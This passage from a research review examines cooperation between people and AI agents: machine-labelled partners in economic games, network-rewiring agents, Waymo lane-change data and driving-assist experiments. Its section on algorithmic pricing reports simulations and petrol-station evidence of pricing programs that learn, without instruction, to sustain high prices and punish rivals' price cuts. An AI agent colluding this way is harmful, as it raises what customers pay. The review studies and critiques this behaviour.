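where d is how much more the other's strategy earns. The number β, called the intensity of selection, measures how much people care about the difference. At β = 0 they copy at random, and at high β they copy only those who earn more. With c = 1, a defector who looks at a Samaritan agent copies it about 48 per cent of the time at β = 0.1, but less than 1 per cent of the time at β = 5. A discriminatory agent never sets this example, because it defects when it meets a defector.

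Putting the numbers above into this version of the model gives the following changes in cooperation, starting from 50 per cent.

| Intensity of selection | Samaritan agents | Discriminatory agents |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1 | +8.8 points | +0.2 points |
| β = 5 | −14.7 points | +6.9 points |

The long-run results follow the same pattern. In a very large population, the equations lead to full cooperation once the share of Samaritan agents exceeds 1 − e^(−βc), which is about 10 per cent at β = 0.1, 63 per cent at β = 1 and 99 per cent at β = 5. Discriminatory agents must make up a third of the population, whatever the value of β, but at low β they act so slowly that chance can undo their effect in a small population. In calculations for 100 people, Booker and colleagues found that Samaritan agents produced more cooperation at low β, even when there were fewer of them, and discriminatory agents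 produced more at high β.

These simulated people only imitate success, more or less accurately. They have no sense of fairness and do not treat machines differently from people unless the modeller adds a separate β for machines. The case for Samaritan agents depends on people copying a strategy that earns less than their own, but in Wang and colleagues' experiment, students who met always-cooperating agents tended to take advantage of them. The published version of the model, *Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's dilemma* (2024), reports that when people can tell machines from humans, cooperation benefits if people disregard how well the machines do. Experiments are needed to test whether real people would do so.

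The case for discriminatory agents has a different weakness. In a single encounter, an agent needs a reliable reputation to know what its partner will do, and the language models that Tewolde and colleagues tested used reputations poorly. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of such models, lists connecting short experiments to long-term evolution as an open problem.

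### One machine among three people

In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) studied how people behave when one member of their group is a machine. Their 236 participants played ten rounds of a public goods game in groups of three people and one program. Each player received 100 tokens a round, and the multiplier was 1.5.

The experimenters told some groups that the fourth player was human and others that it was an AI. In both cases, the fourth player was a program that used one of three strategies: it contributed everything, contributed nothing, or matched the group's average from the previous round. After each round, players saw only the group's total, so they could not tell who had given what.

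The researchers had predicted that people would contribute less with an AI in the group, but the AI label had no significant effect. Contributions were an estimated 0.5 tokens lower with it, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 3.9 tokens lower to 2.9 higher. A formal test ruled out an effect of more than 5 tokens in either direction, or 5 per cent of what each player received. The true margin may be somewhat wider, because the regression behind the interval does not allow for people in the same group influencing one another. The regression also holds constant what everyone gave in the previous round, so it would miss part of an effect that built up over time.

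People's contributions depended mostly on what they and the others had given in the previous round. They gave 0.28 tokens more for each extra token they had given themselves, and 0.14 more for each extra token from the others. The program's strategy made no significant difference, but this regression is a poor test of its effect because it holds constant the others' previous contributions, which presumably include the program's. People saw only totals, so those contributions are the main way a generous or selfish program could influence them.

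### Three supposed machines

*Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* (Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025) did find a machine penalty in a similar game. The 1,988 participants played 20 rounds in groups of four, with 20 tokens a round and a multiplier of 1.6. Every player was a person, but the researchers told some participants that their three partners were machines. Any difference between these participants and the rest therefore came from what they believed about their partners, not from how real machines behaved.

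The researchers also varied what players could see and do after each round. A reward or punishment cost the giver 4 tokens and raised or lowered the other player's earnings by 12.

| After each round, players could | Machine penalty in tokens (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| See the group's total | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| See what each member gave | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| See this and reward members | 2.2 to 5.9 |
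| See this and punish members | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| See this and do either | −1.5 to 2.3 |

Rewards and punishments each raised contributions with both supposed machines and known humans, so the gap between the two remained. It closed only when people had both tools. Compared with having one tool, people with both gave 1.8 tokens more with supposed machines and about 1 token less with known humans, though the decrease could be due to chance. Part of the gap may therefore have closed because people cooperated less with one another, which a designer would not want.

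People used punishment in only 2 to 4 per cent of opportunities, so the threat probably mattered more than the punishments themselves. When only rewards were available, people who had just received two or three from supposed machines gave less in the next round, as if testing whether the rewards would continue. People rewarded by known humans kept their contributions steady. The drop with supposed machines disappeared when punishment was also possible. Makovi and colleagues noticed this pattern after collecting the data, so an experiment designed to test it is still needed.

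The supposed machines were people, so they also rewarded and punished as people do. Real agents may reward and punish differently. In the experiment of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, GPT-4o never punished anyone, so people who learned this would have had no threat of punishment to respond to.

### Why the two results may differ

When players saw only totals, Makovi and colleagues measured a penalty of 12 to 20 per cent of what each player received, well above the 5 per cent that Mutzner and colleagues ruled out. Mutzner and colleagues suggest that the results differ because their own players could not see individual contributions and people were in the majority.

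The first reason does not fully explain the penalty. In the experiment by Makovi and colleagues, the penalty was about as large in groups that saw only totals as in groups that could see who gave what. The second reason has better support. In an exploratory part of the same experiment, groups told that only one or two of the other players were machines contributed as much as groups that believed everyone was human.

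But a human majority may matter only because of how the game works. In a public goods game, a player cannot give less to a machine without also giving less to everyone else. In the groups of Mutzner and colleagues, a smaller contribution reduced the payoffs of three other players, two of whom were people. Where all three partners were supposedly machines, a selfish player had no reason to think that any person would lose.

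Bargaining is a useful comparison because it lets people treat each partner differently. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people in groups of three repeatedly divided 12 points. Any two players could agree on a division and leave the third with nothing. Each player saw the other two labelled as Human or AI, although all the players were people.

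In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned about 18 per cent less than players labelled Human. The gap was larger where most players had the Human label (£0.22 a round) than where most had the AI label (£0.12). Players labelled AI were left out of agreements slightly more often, but most of the gap came from their smaller shares in the agreements they joined. Players labelled Human who faced one opponent with each label opened by offering 3.3 points to the Human and 2.4 to the AI. Telling players that the AI acted for a human did not clearly help the players labelled AI.

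This comparison is indirect because dividing a fixed number of points is not a social dilemma. It suggests that people penalise a machine when they can do so without hurting other people. A stronger test would be a public goods game in a mixed group where members can reward and punish each other individually. Makovi and colleagues allowed rewards and punishments only in groups where the participant's fellow members were supposedly all human or all machine.

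### An agent that rearranges the group

A machine can also influence cooperation without playing. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to recommend which links to make or break in a network of 16 people. In each of 15 rounds, each person either cooperates with all their neighbours, paying 0.05 units per neighbour to give each 0.10, or defects on all of them. The agent bases its recommendations on the network and everyone's last choice, and players can refuse them.

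The agent learned by trial and error in up to 50 million rounds with simulated players, whose choices followed formulas fitted to data from real groups. McKee and colleagues then tested the trained agent with 208 new people and compared it with three baselines. One never changed the network, and another recommended changes at random. The third separated defectors from cooperators and linked cooperators together, an approach from Shirado and Christakis's *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (2020).

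| Recommendations | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|
| None | 42.8% |
| Random | 57.0% |
| Separating defectors from cooperators | 61.2% |
| Trained agent | 77.7% |

Cooperation started at 69.5 per cent on average, so only the trained agent raised it instead of slowing its decline. The agent nearly always recommended linking two cooperators and breaking links between two defectors. Early in the game it connected many defectors to cooperators, but later it increasingly recommended cutting such links. Well-connected cooperators came to form the centre of the network, while defectors ended up at the edge with a few neighbours, almost all cooperators.

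To test whether this pattern explained the result, the researchers wrote a simple rule that imitated it. The rule recommended cutting a link between a cooperator and a defector with a probability of 4.8 per cent in the first round, rising to 72.2 per cent in the last. In 14 new groups, it worked about as well as the neural network. Cooperation declined under two other rules that created at least as many links as the agent but without regard to who had cooperated. Cooperation therefore depended on who was connected to whom, and a platform could use the simple rule without having to trust an opaque network.

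People became more cooperative under the trained agent even though defectors never earned less on average than cooperators. People who merely imitated success, like those in the evolutionary models, would not have done so in these conditions. McKee and colleagues suggest that fairness and conformity played a part. Imitation of success is therefore a poor guide to how people respond to a machine's intervention, at least over 15 rounds. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) trains a similar planner on simulated people who follow the same imitation rule as in the model of Booker and colleagues, so the planner's policy would need to be tested with real groups.

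In a related experiment, the agent distributed resources instead of links. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), people received shares of a common pool and chose whether to pay back with interest or keep the money. The agent, trained on neural networks that imitated human players, gave more when the pool was full and temporarily gave less to people who kept their share. Players' total surplus was larger than under fixed rules of unconditional generosity or conditional cooperation, and their gains were roughly equal.

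Both agents pursued the group's welfare because their designers chose that objective. Dezfouli and colleagues showed with their two trust-game agents that the same training method can serve a less benign objective. In the network game, players have some protection because they can refuse recommendations, but in the resource game the agent controls what people receive.

### Carry-over to dealings between people

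Interacting with machines may also affect how people later treat one another. Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, tested this in two experiments with 4,171 American adults. Participants played ten rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma with a program and then ten with another participant. The researchers described the program as either a bot or a person. It always cooperated, always defected, chose at random or played tit-for-tat.

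People who believed they had played with a bot cooperated less with the next person, however the bot had behaved. In the second experiment, their odds of cooperating were 26 per cent lower, which would reduce a 60 per cent chance of cooperating to about 53 per cent. The effect was larger in the first experiment, but there the people who had played with a bot were also more likely to doubt that their second partner was real. Harrell and Traeger had paired participants whose first partners had behaved alike, which may have contributed to these doubts. In the second experiment they paired people at random, and the difference in suspicion disappeared.

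The first partner's behaviour also affected how people treated the next person, about equally whether that partner was a bot or a supposed human. People whose first partner had played tit-for-tat or cooperated unconditionally treated the next person better than those whose first partner had played at random. In the second experiment, this advantage was gone by about the fifth round after tit-for-tat and the third after unconditional cooperation. People whose first partner had always defected began normally with their new partner, but by the fourth round they were cooperating less, and this lasted. A company can therefore reduce the harm to later dealings between people by deploying an agent that reciprocates, though people would cooperate more afterwards if their first partner had been a person playing the same strategy.

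Lower empathy may explain part of the general effect of playing with a bot. Before the first game, people reported less empathy for a bot than for a supposed human, and those who reported less also cooperated less with their second partner. But the researchers measured empathy without varying it, so a third factor could have caused both the lower empathy and the lower cooperation.

Evidence from other settings is mixed. *AI-Powered Individualism and Relational AI* (Shirado, 2025) reports driving experiments in which people kept driving selfishly after automatic steering assistance ended. Mutzner and colleagues, by contrast, had participants play a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma with a member of their former group and found no sign that the AI label had affected their choices. A single machine among several people may affect later behavior less than a machine that is someone's only partner.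 But each participant made only one decision in the Prisoner's Dilemma test, so it could easily have missed an effect of the size that Harrell and Traeger found.

### How many machines, and what kind

The effect of adding machines depends on the rules of the game. In the public goods game of Makovi and colleagues, replacing one or two of a person's partners with supposed machines made no detectable difference, but replacing all three did. In bargaining, a lone machine may be worst off. Godazgar and colleagues found that players labelled Human earned £0.15 a round more than players labelled AI when both opponents were labelled Human, and £0.10 more when both were labelled AI. The ranges around these estimates overlap, but the results do not support the idea that a machine does best among people.

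A machine's behaviour can matter more than its label if people have a chance to learn how it behaves. The gap in bargaining did not shrink over ten rounds, but the players labelled AI there were ordinary people, so participants had no better behaviour to discover. In three experiments with 975 participants in total, people chose partners from groups that included bots more generous than humans (Jiang, 2025). When the bots' identity was hidden, people credited some of the bots' good behaviour to humans and did not favour the bots. Disclosure made people less likely to choose bots at first, but it also let them learn how each kind of partner behaved, and the bots gradually won more partners than the humans did.

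This is encouraging for honest disclosure. But agents that pass every test of their own conduct could still weaken cooperation among the people around them if well-behaved machines draw partners away from people and time spent with machines makes people less cooperative with one another.

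## Observations of deployed systems: driverless cars and pricing algorithms

People in the experiments so far knew they were in a study, played for small sums and stopped after a few hundred rounds at most. The public encounters driverless cars and pricing programs every day and has had years to learn how they behave. Cooperation in traffic helps almost everyone, while cooperation among sellers keeps prices high at the buyers' expense.

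### Giving way

Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, treat two cars meeting head-on on a single-lane road as a game of Chicken. A driver with a clear run gains b, and a driver who pulls onto the verge loses c, which is less than b. If both drivers go straight, they crash and get nothing. The payoffs below use b = 10 and c = 4, with the row driver's payoff listed first.

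| | Partner gives way | Partner goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Driver gives way | 6, 6 | 6, 10 |
| Driver goes straight | 10, 6 | 0, 0 |

Each driver wants to do the opposite of the other, so a single meeting has no obvious solution. Two drivers who meet repeatedly can take turns and average 8 points each, compared with 6 if both always give way.

Strangers in traffic can't take turns in this way because they seldom meet again. But the cars in a driverless fleet run much the same software, so a driver who has seen one give way can expect the next to do the same. If the fleet's cars always give way, the driver can safely go straight and get 10 points every time.

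Millard-Ball (2018) made a similar argument and predicted that other road users would widely exploit such cars. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, looked for this behaviour on American roads.

### Cutting in front of a driverless car

The data came from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its cars record their own movements and those of surrounding traffic.

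1. The researchers kept 25,906 short recordings in which the Waymo car had held a speed of at least 18 km/h for five seconds.
2. A program searched these for human-driven cars that moved over from the next lane and ended up ahead of another car, no more than 25 metres in front of it when they crossed over. Further conditions, such as a minimum speed, excluded parked cars and drifting within a lane.
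3. The researchers sorted these cut-ins by the car behind. It was the Waymo in 706 cases and another human-driven car nearby in 3,172.
4. They measured the gap from the rear bumper of the car cutting in to the front bumper of the car behind, at the moment of crossing into the lane.

| | Ahead of a Waymo | Ahead of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Median gap, car behind at 40 to 65 km/h | 7.51 m | 9.25 m |
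| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |
| Median speed advantage over the car behind | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |

Drivers cutting in left about two metres less space in front of a Waymo. The difference is too large to attribute to chance, but small compared with the variation between cut-ins. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that drivers may be taking advantage of a car they know will not contest the space, or may have noticed that it brakes reliably and correctly judged that a shorter gap is safe. The recordings cannot distinguish between these explanations because they do not show what drivers were thinking.

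Some of the figures fit the first explanation poorly. The shortest gaps were rarer in front of a Waymo. The larger speed difference also fits poorly, because a car that cuts in faster than the car behind is pulling away from it. An advantage of 6.9 km/h adds nearly two metres to the gap every second. Alhuraish and colleagues treat this difference as a sign of exploitation because they describe it as drivers approaching the Waymo at a higher closing speed. A driver who is pulling away can safely accept a smaller gap, and the check in the table's second row matched only the speed of the car behind, not the difference in speed between the two cars.

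Waymo's own driving is another possible cause. Its cars keep a longer distance from the car ahead, which may leave spaces that a human driver would have closed. Drivers who would otherwise have waited could then move in, so the recorded gaps would be shorter even if nobody treated the Waymo differently.

The measurements are also doubtful. For the Waymo group, the median smallest distance during the whole lane change is 12.1 metres, which is larger than the median gap on entry. That is impossible if the period measured includes the moment of entry, as the paper's definition implies. The median lane change took 0.6 seconds, barely above the program's 0.5-second minimum, so some of the events may be tracking errors rather than real lane changes.

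*Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021), which introduced the dataset, reports that Waymo searched its recordings for interesting interactions, so the company did not collect the data to measure ordinary traffic either. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025) compared the dataset with separate recordings of driverless taxis in Phoenix and found that it contains too few short following distances and sharp decelerations. Neither problem would by itself create a difference between Waymos and other cars, but both make the size of that difference uncertain.

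Earlier field studies are consistent with this but do not establish the cause. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) reviews several in which people followed automated cars more closely than human-driven ones, and one that attributed drivers' reactions to their trust in the technology rather than to how the car drove. In a field experiment by Zhao and colleagues, drivers behaved differently only when they could see that the car was automated. This suggests that drivers' beliefs about the car affect how they respond to it, as in the games where people exploit machines they expect to cooperate.

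### How often a lane change is a dilemma

Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025), in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, used the same dataset to find out how often a lane change is a social dilemma. They extracted 7,636 lane changes and used a clustering program to divide the drivers changing lanes into two groups by how they drove, then did the same for the drivers behind them. They called the slower, gentler group of lane changers cooperative, along with the group of drivers behind that slowed down to make room.

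They then estimated the payoffs that would best explain these choices, given the cars' speeds and positions just before the lane change, and checked whether those payoffs had the structure of a social dilemma, much as Leibo and colleagues did for Gathering. A lane change fails this test if, for example, a driver does best by cooperating.

About 4 per cent of the lane changes were dilemmas for the driver changing lanes, and 11 per cent were dilemmas for the driver behind. According to the published counts, 33 of the 7,636 lane changes were dilemmas for both drivers, and none of those involved a Waymo. More often, only one driver faced a dilemma. On this evidence, the symmetrical games used in laboratories are a poor model of most lane changes.

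The same counts show how people treated each kind of partner.

| Human driver's role | Cooperative with a human driver | Cooperative with a Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Changing lanes | 57% | 61% |
| Behind, as the other car moves in | 25% | 32% |

People were thus slightly more cooperative with Waymos in both roles, which runs against the idea that people exploit them. The two papers do not quite contradict each other, because a driver who slips gently into a short gap can still count as cooperative here. The percentages are also not adjusted for differences in traffic. The dataset yields only completed lane changes, so drivers who refused to let anyone in are missing. Chung and colleagues present their work mainly as a method because the data have known inaccuracies.

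They also simulated behaviour over time, and cooperation rose whatever the share of automated cars. But the simulated drivers learned by copying neighbours who scored better, a rule that poorly predicted how people behaved in the network experiment of McKee and colleagues.

### "Confidently assertive"

Waymo published the dataset in 2021, when its cars had a reputation for extreme caution. Bindley (2025) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* article *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* that the cars had become less cautious. At a four-way stop in San Francisco, one Waymo set off with the car beside it instead of waiting its turn. A pedestrian described a Waymo that began to accelerate as soon as he had passed in front of it.

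Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". Ludwick said this was necessary to expand on San Francisco's busy streets, and that overly passive cars disrupt traffic. His stated reason is the flow of traffic, though Bindley compares the cars to a nice guy tired of being taken advantage of.

A driverless car that lets everyone go first at a junction helps the drivers crossing its path but delays those queuing behind it. Unconditional cooperation can therefore harm outsiders even when no one sets out to exploit it. A car that takes its turn more firmly could reduce this delay, but it may also press a cautious pedestrian into giving up their turn.

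*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, and 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco. But its data run from 2021 to 2024, before the reports of more assertive driving.

The software change could show why drivers cut in closer. If they were exploiting a car that never contested a space, the gaps should have grown once the cars began to hold their position. If they were relying on the car to brake, the gaps should have changed much less. Comparing recordings from the same streets before and after the update would be more informative than comparing Waymos with human drivers again, because Waymos differ from human drivers in many ways.

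A driverless car also has few ways to reciprocate. Tit-for-tat would require it to retaliate against a driver who cuts in, which is dangerous, and pointless if the two never meet again. It can instead make defection less rewarding by giving up less space. Anything drivers learn from this applies to the fleet as a whole.

### People who program their own cars

Waymo decides how its cars drive, but a private owner might one day choose the settings. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019) asked whether people would program a car to be more selfish than they are themselves. Carne, in *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition*, describes their five experiments, with a total of 1,225 participants. Each participant chose between running the car's air conditioning for their own comfort and leaving it off to help the environment.

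People cooperated more when they programmed the car in advance than when they made each decision as it arose. The second experiment traced this to the short-term reward being less prominent in people's minds when they were programming. The effect remained when people could reprogram the car during the interaction, and also appeared in an abstract dilemma without cars. Gratch says in USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019) that the team had expected the opposite.

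Setting an air conditioner is very different from negotiating a contested junction, where giving way takes time and a mistake can cause a crash. De Melo and colleagues also point out that manufacturers and governments may share in the decision. Waymo's engineers program their cars in advance too, yet the cars became more assertive. A company that measures every delay is constantly aware of the time lost by giving way, so the mechanism that made the volunteers more generous may not apply to it. The fourth experiment suggests that owners could also make their cars more assertive, because participants adjusted their programs to how others had behaved. A generous setting might not last long if other drivers took advantage of it.

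### When the car steers itself out of trouble

Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis studied a third arrangement, in which people drive and the car helps them avoid a collision. They recruited 300 people online and paired them. Each person drove a small robot car by remote control, using the view from its camera, towards their partner's car coming the other way on a single-lane road. Each pair played ten rounds. A driver could earn up to $1.50 a round, and earned less the longer they took to reach the far end. Leaving the road cut a car's speed by 75 per cent.

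Some cars only warned the driver. Others stopped automatically once when something was close ahead, then left the driver to decide what to do. A third group swerved automatically at the last moment, and a fourth had both systems. Half of the pairs could also send the messages "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" while driving. The table gives the share of rounds that were part of a turn-taking sequence.

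| Assistance | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Automatic braking did not significantly increase turn-taking, but it made people more willing to give way because the stop gave them time to decide. Without messages, one driver gave way to the other in 48.6 per cent of rounds with automatic braking and 34.6 per cent without assistance. With automatic steering, the share fell to 4.7 per cent, as most drivers headed straight for each other and relied on the system to swerve.

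The payoffs explain much of this. Suppose each driver loses 3 points when the car swerves automatically. Two drivers who both go straight then get 7 each instead of crashing. Going straight is now better whatever the partner does, because it earns 7 points instead of 6 if the partner also goes straight, and 10 instead of 6 if the partner gives way. Shirado and colleagues call the new game a Prisoner's Dilemma. By this report's definition it isn't a social dilemma, because drivers who both go straight do better than drivers who both give way.

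Taking turns would still be best in this example, at 8 points, but only because an automatic swerve loses more than half as many points as a manual one. In the experiment, the loss seems to have been smaller than that. Pairs with automatic steering crashed less and earned more than any other group, including the pairs who took turns. With messages available, they averaged 65 cents a round, against 56 cents for people driving unassisted, so their loss of reciprocity did them no financial harm.

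The pairs with both systems are better evidence that people had lost something useful. Their cars stopped and then swerved slowly, so taking turns would have given the highest payoff, but the drivers rarely did. In a smaller follow-up, drivers who had used automatic steering for five rounds did not give way significantly more often after it was switched off. This could be a lasting change in how people treat each other, but five rounds and 15 pairs are too few to show how long it lasts.

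*Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025) compared the physical robot cars with virtual cars on a screen in an experiment with 240 people. Nobody with automatic steering took turns in either setting. Among people without it, messages raised turn-taking from 4.7 to 24.7 per cent of rounds with physical cars, but only from 15.3 to 17.3 per cent with virtual ones. People also crashed more often with virtual cars. Driving experiments done entirely on a screen may therefore underestimate how well people coordinate when the cars are real.

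Both drivers in these pairs were people with the same equipment, so the results do not directly describe a person who meets a driverless car. But that person is in a similar position to a driver with automatic steering. If the other car will always brake or swerve in time, the person can safely go straight and has little reason to work out an arrangement with it.

### How programs learn to keep prices high

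Two sellers of the same product also face a social dilemma. Each can win customers by undercutting the other, but if both cut prices, both earn less.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano and colleagues simulated such a market with Q-learners. Each program repeatedly set a price using the update rule from the first section, with its own profit as the reward and a short memory of both sellers' past prices as the state. The programs could not communicate and had no instructions to cooperate, yet they ended up with prices above the competitive level.

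According to *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024), Calvano and colleagues found that when one program cut its price, the other did the same in response, and then both prices slowly climbed back.

A hypothetical example shows why such a response would deter a price cut. Suppose each seller earns 100 a day at the competitive price and 150 at the high price, and a seller who undercuts the other earns 185 that day. If both then earn 110, 125 and 140 over the next three days before returning to 150, the seller who cut the price gains 35 on the first day but loses 75 over the next three, a net loss of 40. The limited punishments in approximate Markov tit-for-tat work the same way, although nobody designed the response here. As the programs explore, each can learn that several days of lower profits follow a price cut.

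High prices are harder to sustain when there are more sellers or when sellers use different pricing programs. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review of the early simulations, describes Hettich's work on a faster learning method that uses a neural network. Profits fell quickly as the number of sellers grew, though they were still slightly above the competitive level with ten. When a faster learner met an ordinary Q-learner, it exploited the slower program instead of colluding with it. Markets in which sellers buy different software may therefore be more competitive than simulations with two identical programs.

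### Whether punishment keeps the prices up

The strongest criticism of the collusion interpretation is that the high prices are real but not explained by collusion. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) rebuilt the simulated market of Calvano and colleagues and tested the pricing algorithms in two further ways.

The original test forces a program to cut its price for one period and then lets it return to its learned behaviour. In the audit, this was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs, which agrees with the original finding. But a seller that wanted to cheat would not have to return to what it had learned, so the audit froze each program's strategy and calculated the most profitable sequence of prices against it. On average, this raised the cheating seller's profit by 17.5 per cent.

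The invented numbers can show how both results are possible. Suppose the rival's frozen rule climbs back to the high price over three days even if the cheating program keeps undercutting it slightly. The cheating program might earn 185 on the first day and 130, 150 and 170 on the next three, then repeat the cycle. That is an average of about 159 a day, more than the 150 from keeping to the high price. The rival's punishment therefore deters only clumsy cheating. On this account, the high prices survive because neither program discovers the more profitable way to cheat.

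In the audit's second test, trained programs were frozen and paired with programs from separate training runs, and coordination fell by 80 per cent. Kasberger and colleagues similarly found that Q-learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma seldom cooperated if they changed partners during training. The programs seem to have learned to coordinate with one particular partner, rather than a general way of dealing with rivals. This is a weakness in a mixed population, but it is good for customers, who pay more when pricing programs coordinate.

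The best reply so far to the audit's criticism is Frick's (2026) *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, which uses soft actor-critic, a more advanced learning method that can set any price instead of choosing from a list. In the simulations that reached high prices, the programs generally punished price cuts in a way that discouraged them. Where they did not, the most a seller could gain by cheating was typically a few hundredths of a per cent. The criticism may therefore apply more to simple Q-learners than to pricing programs in general.

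Neither result shows which algorithms real sellers use. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) points out that most of the simulations use Q-learning, although there is no evidence that it is widespread in commercial pricing. It also distinguishes high prices from collusion, since collusion is only one way of sustaining them. Customers lose the same amount either way, so the distinction matters mainly for choosing a remedy. A ban on retaliation would not lower prices that do not depend on it.

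### Petrol stations in Germany

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark and colleagues looked for the effect in a real market. German petrol stations have to report every price change to a public authority, and pricing software became widely available to them around 2017. The stations did not announce when they adopted it, so the researchers inferred adoption from abrupt, lasting shifts in how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were and how quickly it responded to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if it showed such shifts on several of these measures.

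*Learning to Charge More* (2025) reports that adopting pricing algorithms raised profit margins only in markets with more than one station. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them had adopted. A 2020 draft of the study reported a 28 per cent increase in margins for pairs of stations that had both adopted, and no change where only one had.

The most informative comparison is with stations that had no rivals, where margins did not rise. If the software had raised margins only by predicting demand better, these stations should have gained too. The result therefore suggests that the software changed how stations competed.

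The cause of the change is less certain. A station with other reasons to expect higher margins might also be more likely to buy software. To address this, the researchers used the decisions of each brand's headquarters, which are less likely to reflect conditions at one station. This works only if headquarters made no other changes at the same time, such as a new pricing policy. The researchers also could not inspect the software, so they could not tell whether it had learned to punish price cuts, followed a fixed rule that matched rivals' prices, or reached high prices in some other way. The simulations show that software can learn to punish price cuts, and the petrol data are consistent with that explanation but also with the others.

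### Markets with human and algorithmic sellers

A laboratory market can fill part of this gap, because the experimenter knows exactly what the program does. *Human-algorithm interaction* (Normann and Sternberg, 2023) compared markets of human sellers with markets in which a program ran one firm, using a version of tit-for-tat adapted to several rivals. Prices were significantly higher with the program in three-firm markets, but did not differ significantly in four-firm markets.

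The firm that used the program earned less than its human rivals, who could undercut it before it responded. A seller might therefore hesitate to adopt such a program alone, even though the other sellers would gain if it did. Whether people knew about the program made no significant difference to prices. This contrasts with the machine penalty in many two-player games, but here the customers were not participants whom the sellers could see, and cooperating with the program also meant cooperating with another person.

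These results differ in part from the petrol data, since a single program was enough to raise prices in the laboratory. This is probably because the laboratory program was built to reciprocate. Commercial software may reciprocate less reliably, or only when competing with software of the same kind.

### What the field can show

Field data have a great advantage over all these experiments because they measure what happened to actual customers and drivers. A simulation can show that two programs are able to learn high prices, but showing that motorists paid more requires data from petrol stations. Field data also cover whole markets over many months, long enough for people to adapt to the machines and for companies to change the machines in response.

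These studies are limited because nobody assigned the machines at random. Waymo's cars differ from human-driven ones in following distance, speed and routes as well as in who is driving. Petrol stations with pricing software differ from those without it in brand and location. The petrol study comes closer to isolating a cause than the traffic studies because it follows the same stations before and after a change, and compares places where the change should matter with places where it shouldn't. The cut-in study compares different cars at one point in time.

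Companies could run better tests than outside researchers can. A fleet operator could, within safe limits, vary how firmly its cars hold their position from day to day and record how other drivers respond. A software vendor could introduce a pricing program in randomly chosen towns. Regulators would like to know the results, but the companies have no obvious reason to publish them.

### What the law treats as collusion

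The cause of high prices matters legally because competition law generally forbids agreements rather than high prices themselves. *Learning to Charge More* explains that sellers in the United States may usually keep prices high if they do so without communicating, and that the same applies to programs that act independently. The American cases it reviews all involved an agreement. In one, people selling posters on Amazon had agreed on prices and then written software to carry out the agreement.

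The main developments of 2025 also concerned the software and data that sellers share. In August, in *Gibson v. Cendyn*, a federal appeals court ruled that hotels on the Las Vegas Strip had not restrained trade merely by each licensing the same pricing software. In November, the Department of Justice proposed a settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The settlement would stop the software from using competing landlords' current private data to set rents. A California law in force since January 2026 restricts shared pricing algorithms when their use is part of an agreement to limit competition or when one party coerces another into following the recommended price.

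None of these measures directly addresses the case in the simulations, where two sellers use separate programs, share nothing and still end up with high prices. In 2018, the legal scholar and economist Joseph Harrington proposed identifying collusion by strategies that reward high prices and punish low ones. Regulators could then test a program by feeding it a rival's price cut and observing how it responds.

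The dispute over punishment shows how such a test could go wrong. Like those in the 2026 audit, a program might retaliate in the standard test but leave a better way of cheating unpunished. *Learning to Charge More* proves that the opposite error is also possible. In its model, Q-learners can settle permanently on high prices without any punishment, so a test for retaliation would clear them. The paper also mentions an alternative, a statistical audit that uses the data a pricing program collects to check whether its behaviour is plausibly non-collusive.

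Engineers who want to build an agent that cooperates safely face a difficulty, because reciprocity protects the agent in other settings, but between sellers Harrington's proposal would treat it as evidence of collusion. A designer could add customers' losses to the agent's objective, and could also build the agent to recognise when its partner is a competitor and then stop cooperating.

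## Why laboratory results may not carry over to deployment

Experiments simplify the situation, so they can isolate causes better than the traffic and petrol studies could. People play for small sums or are replaced by programs, a learner trains with one partner, and players usually keep what they win instead of acting for someone else. Any of these simplifications could change the result, and researchers have studied some far more than others.

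### Whether games predict behaviour elsewhere

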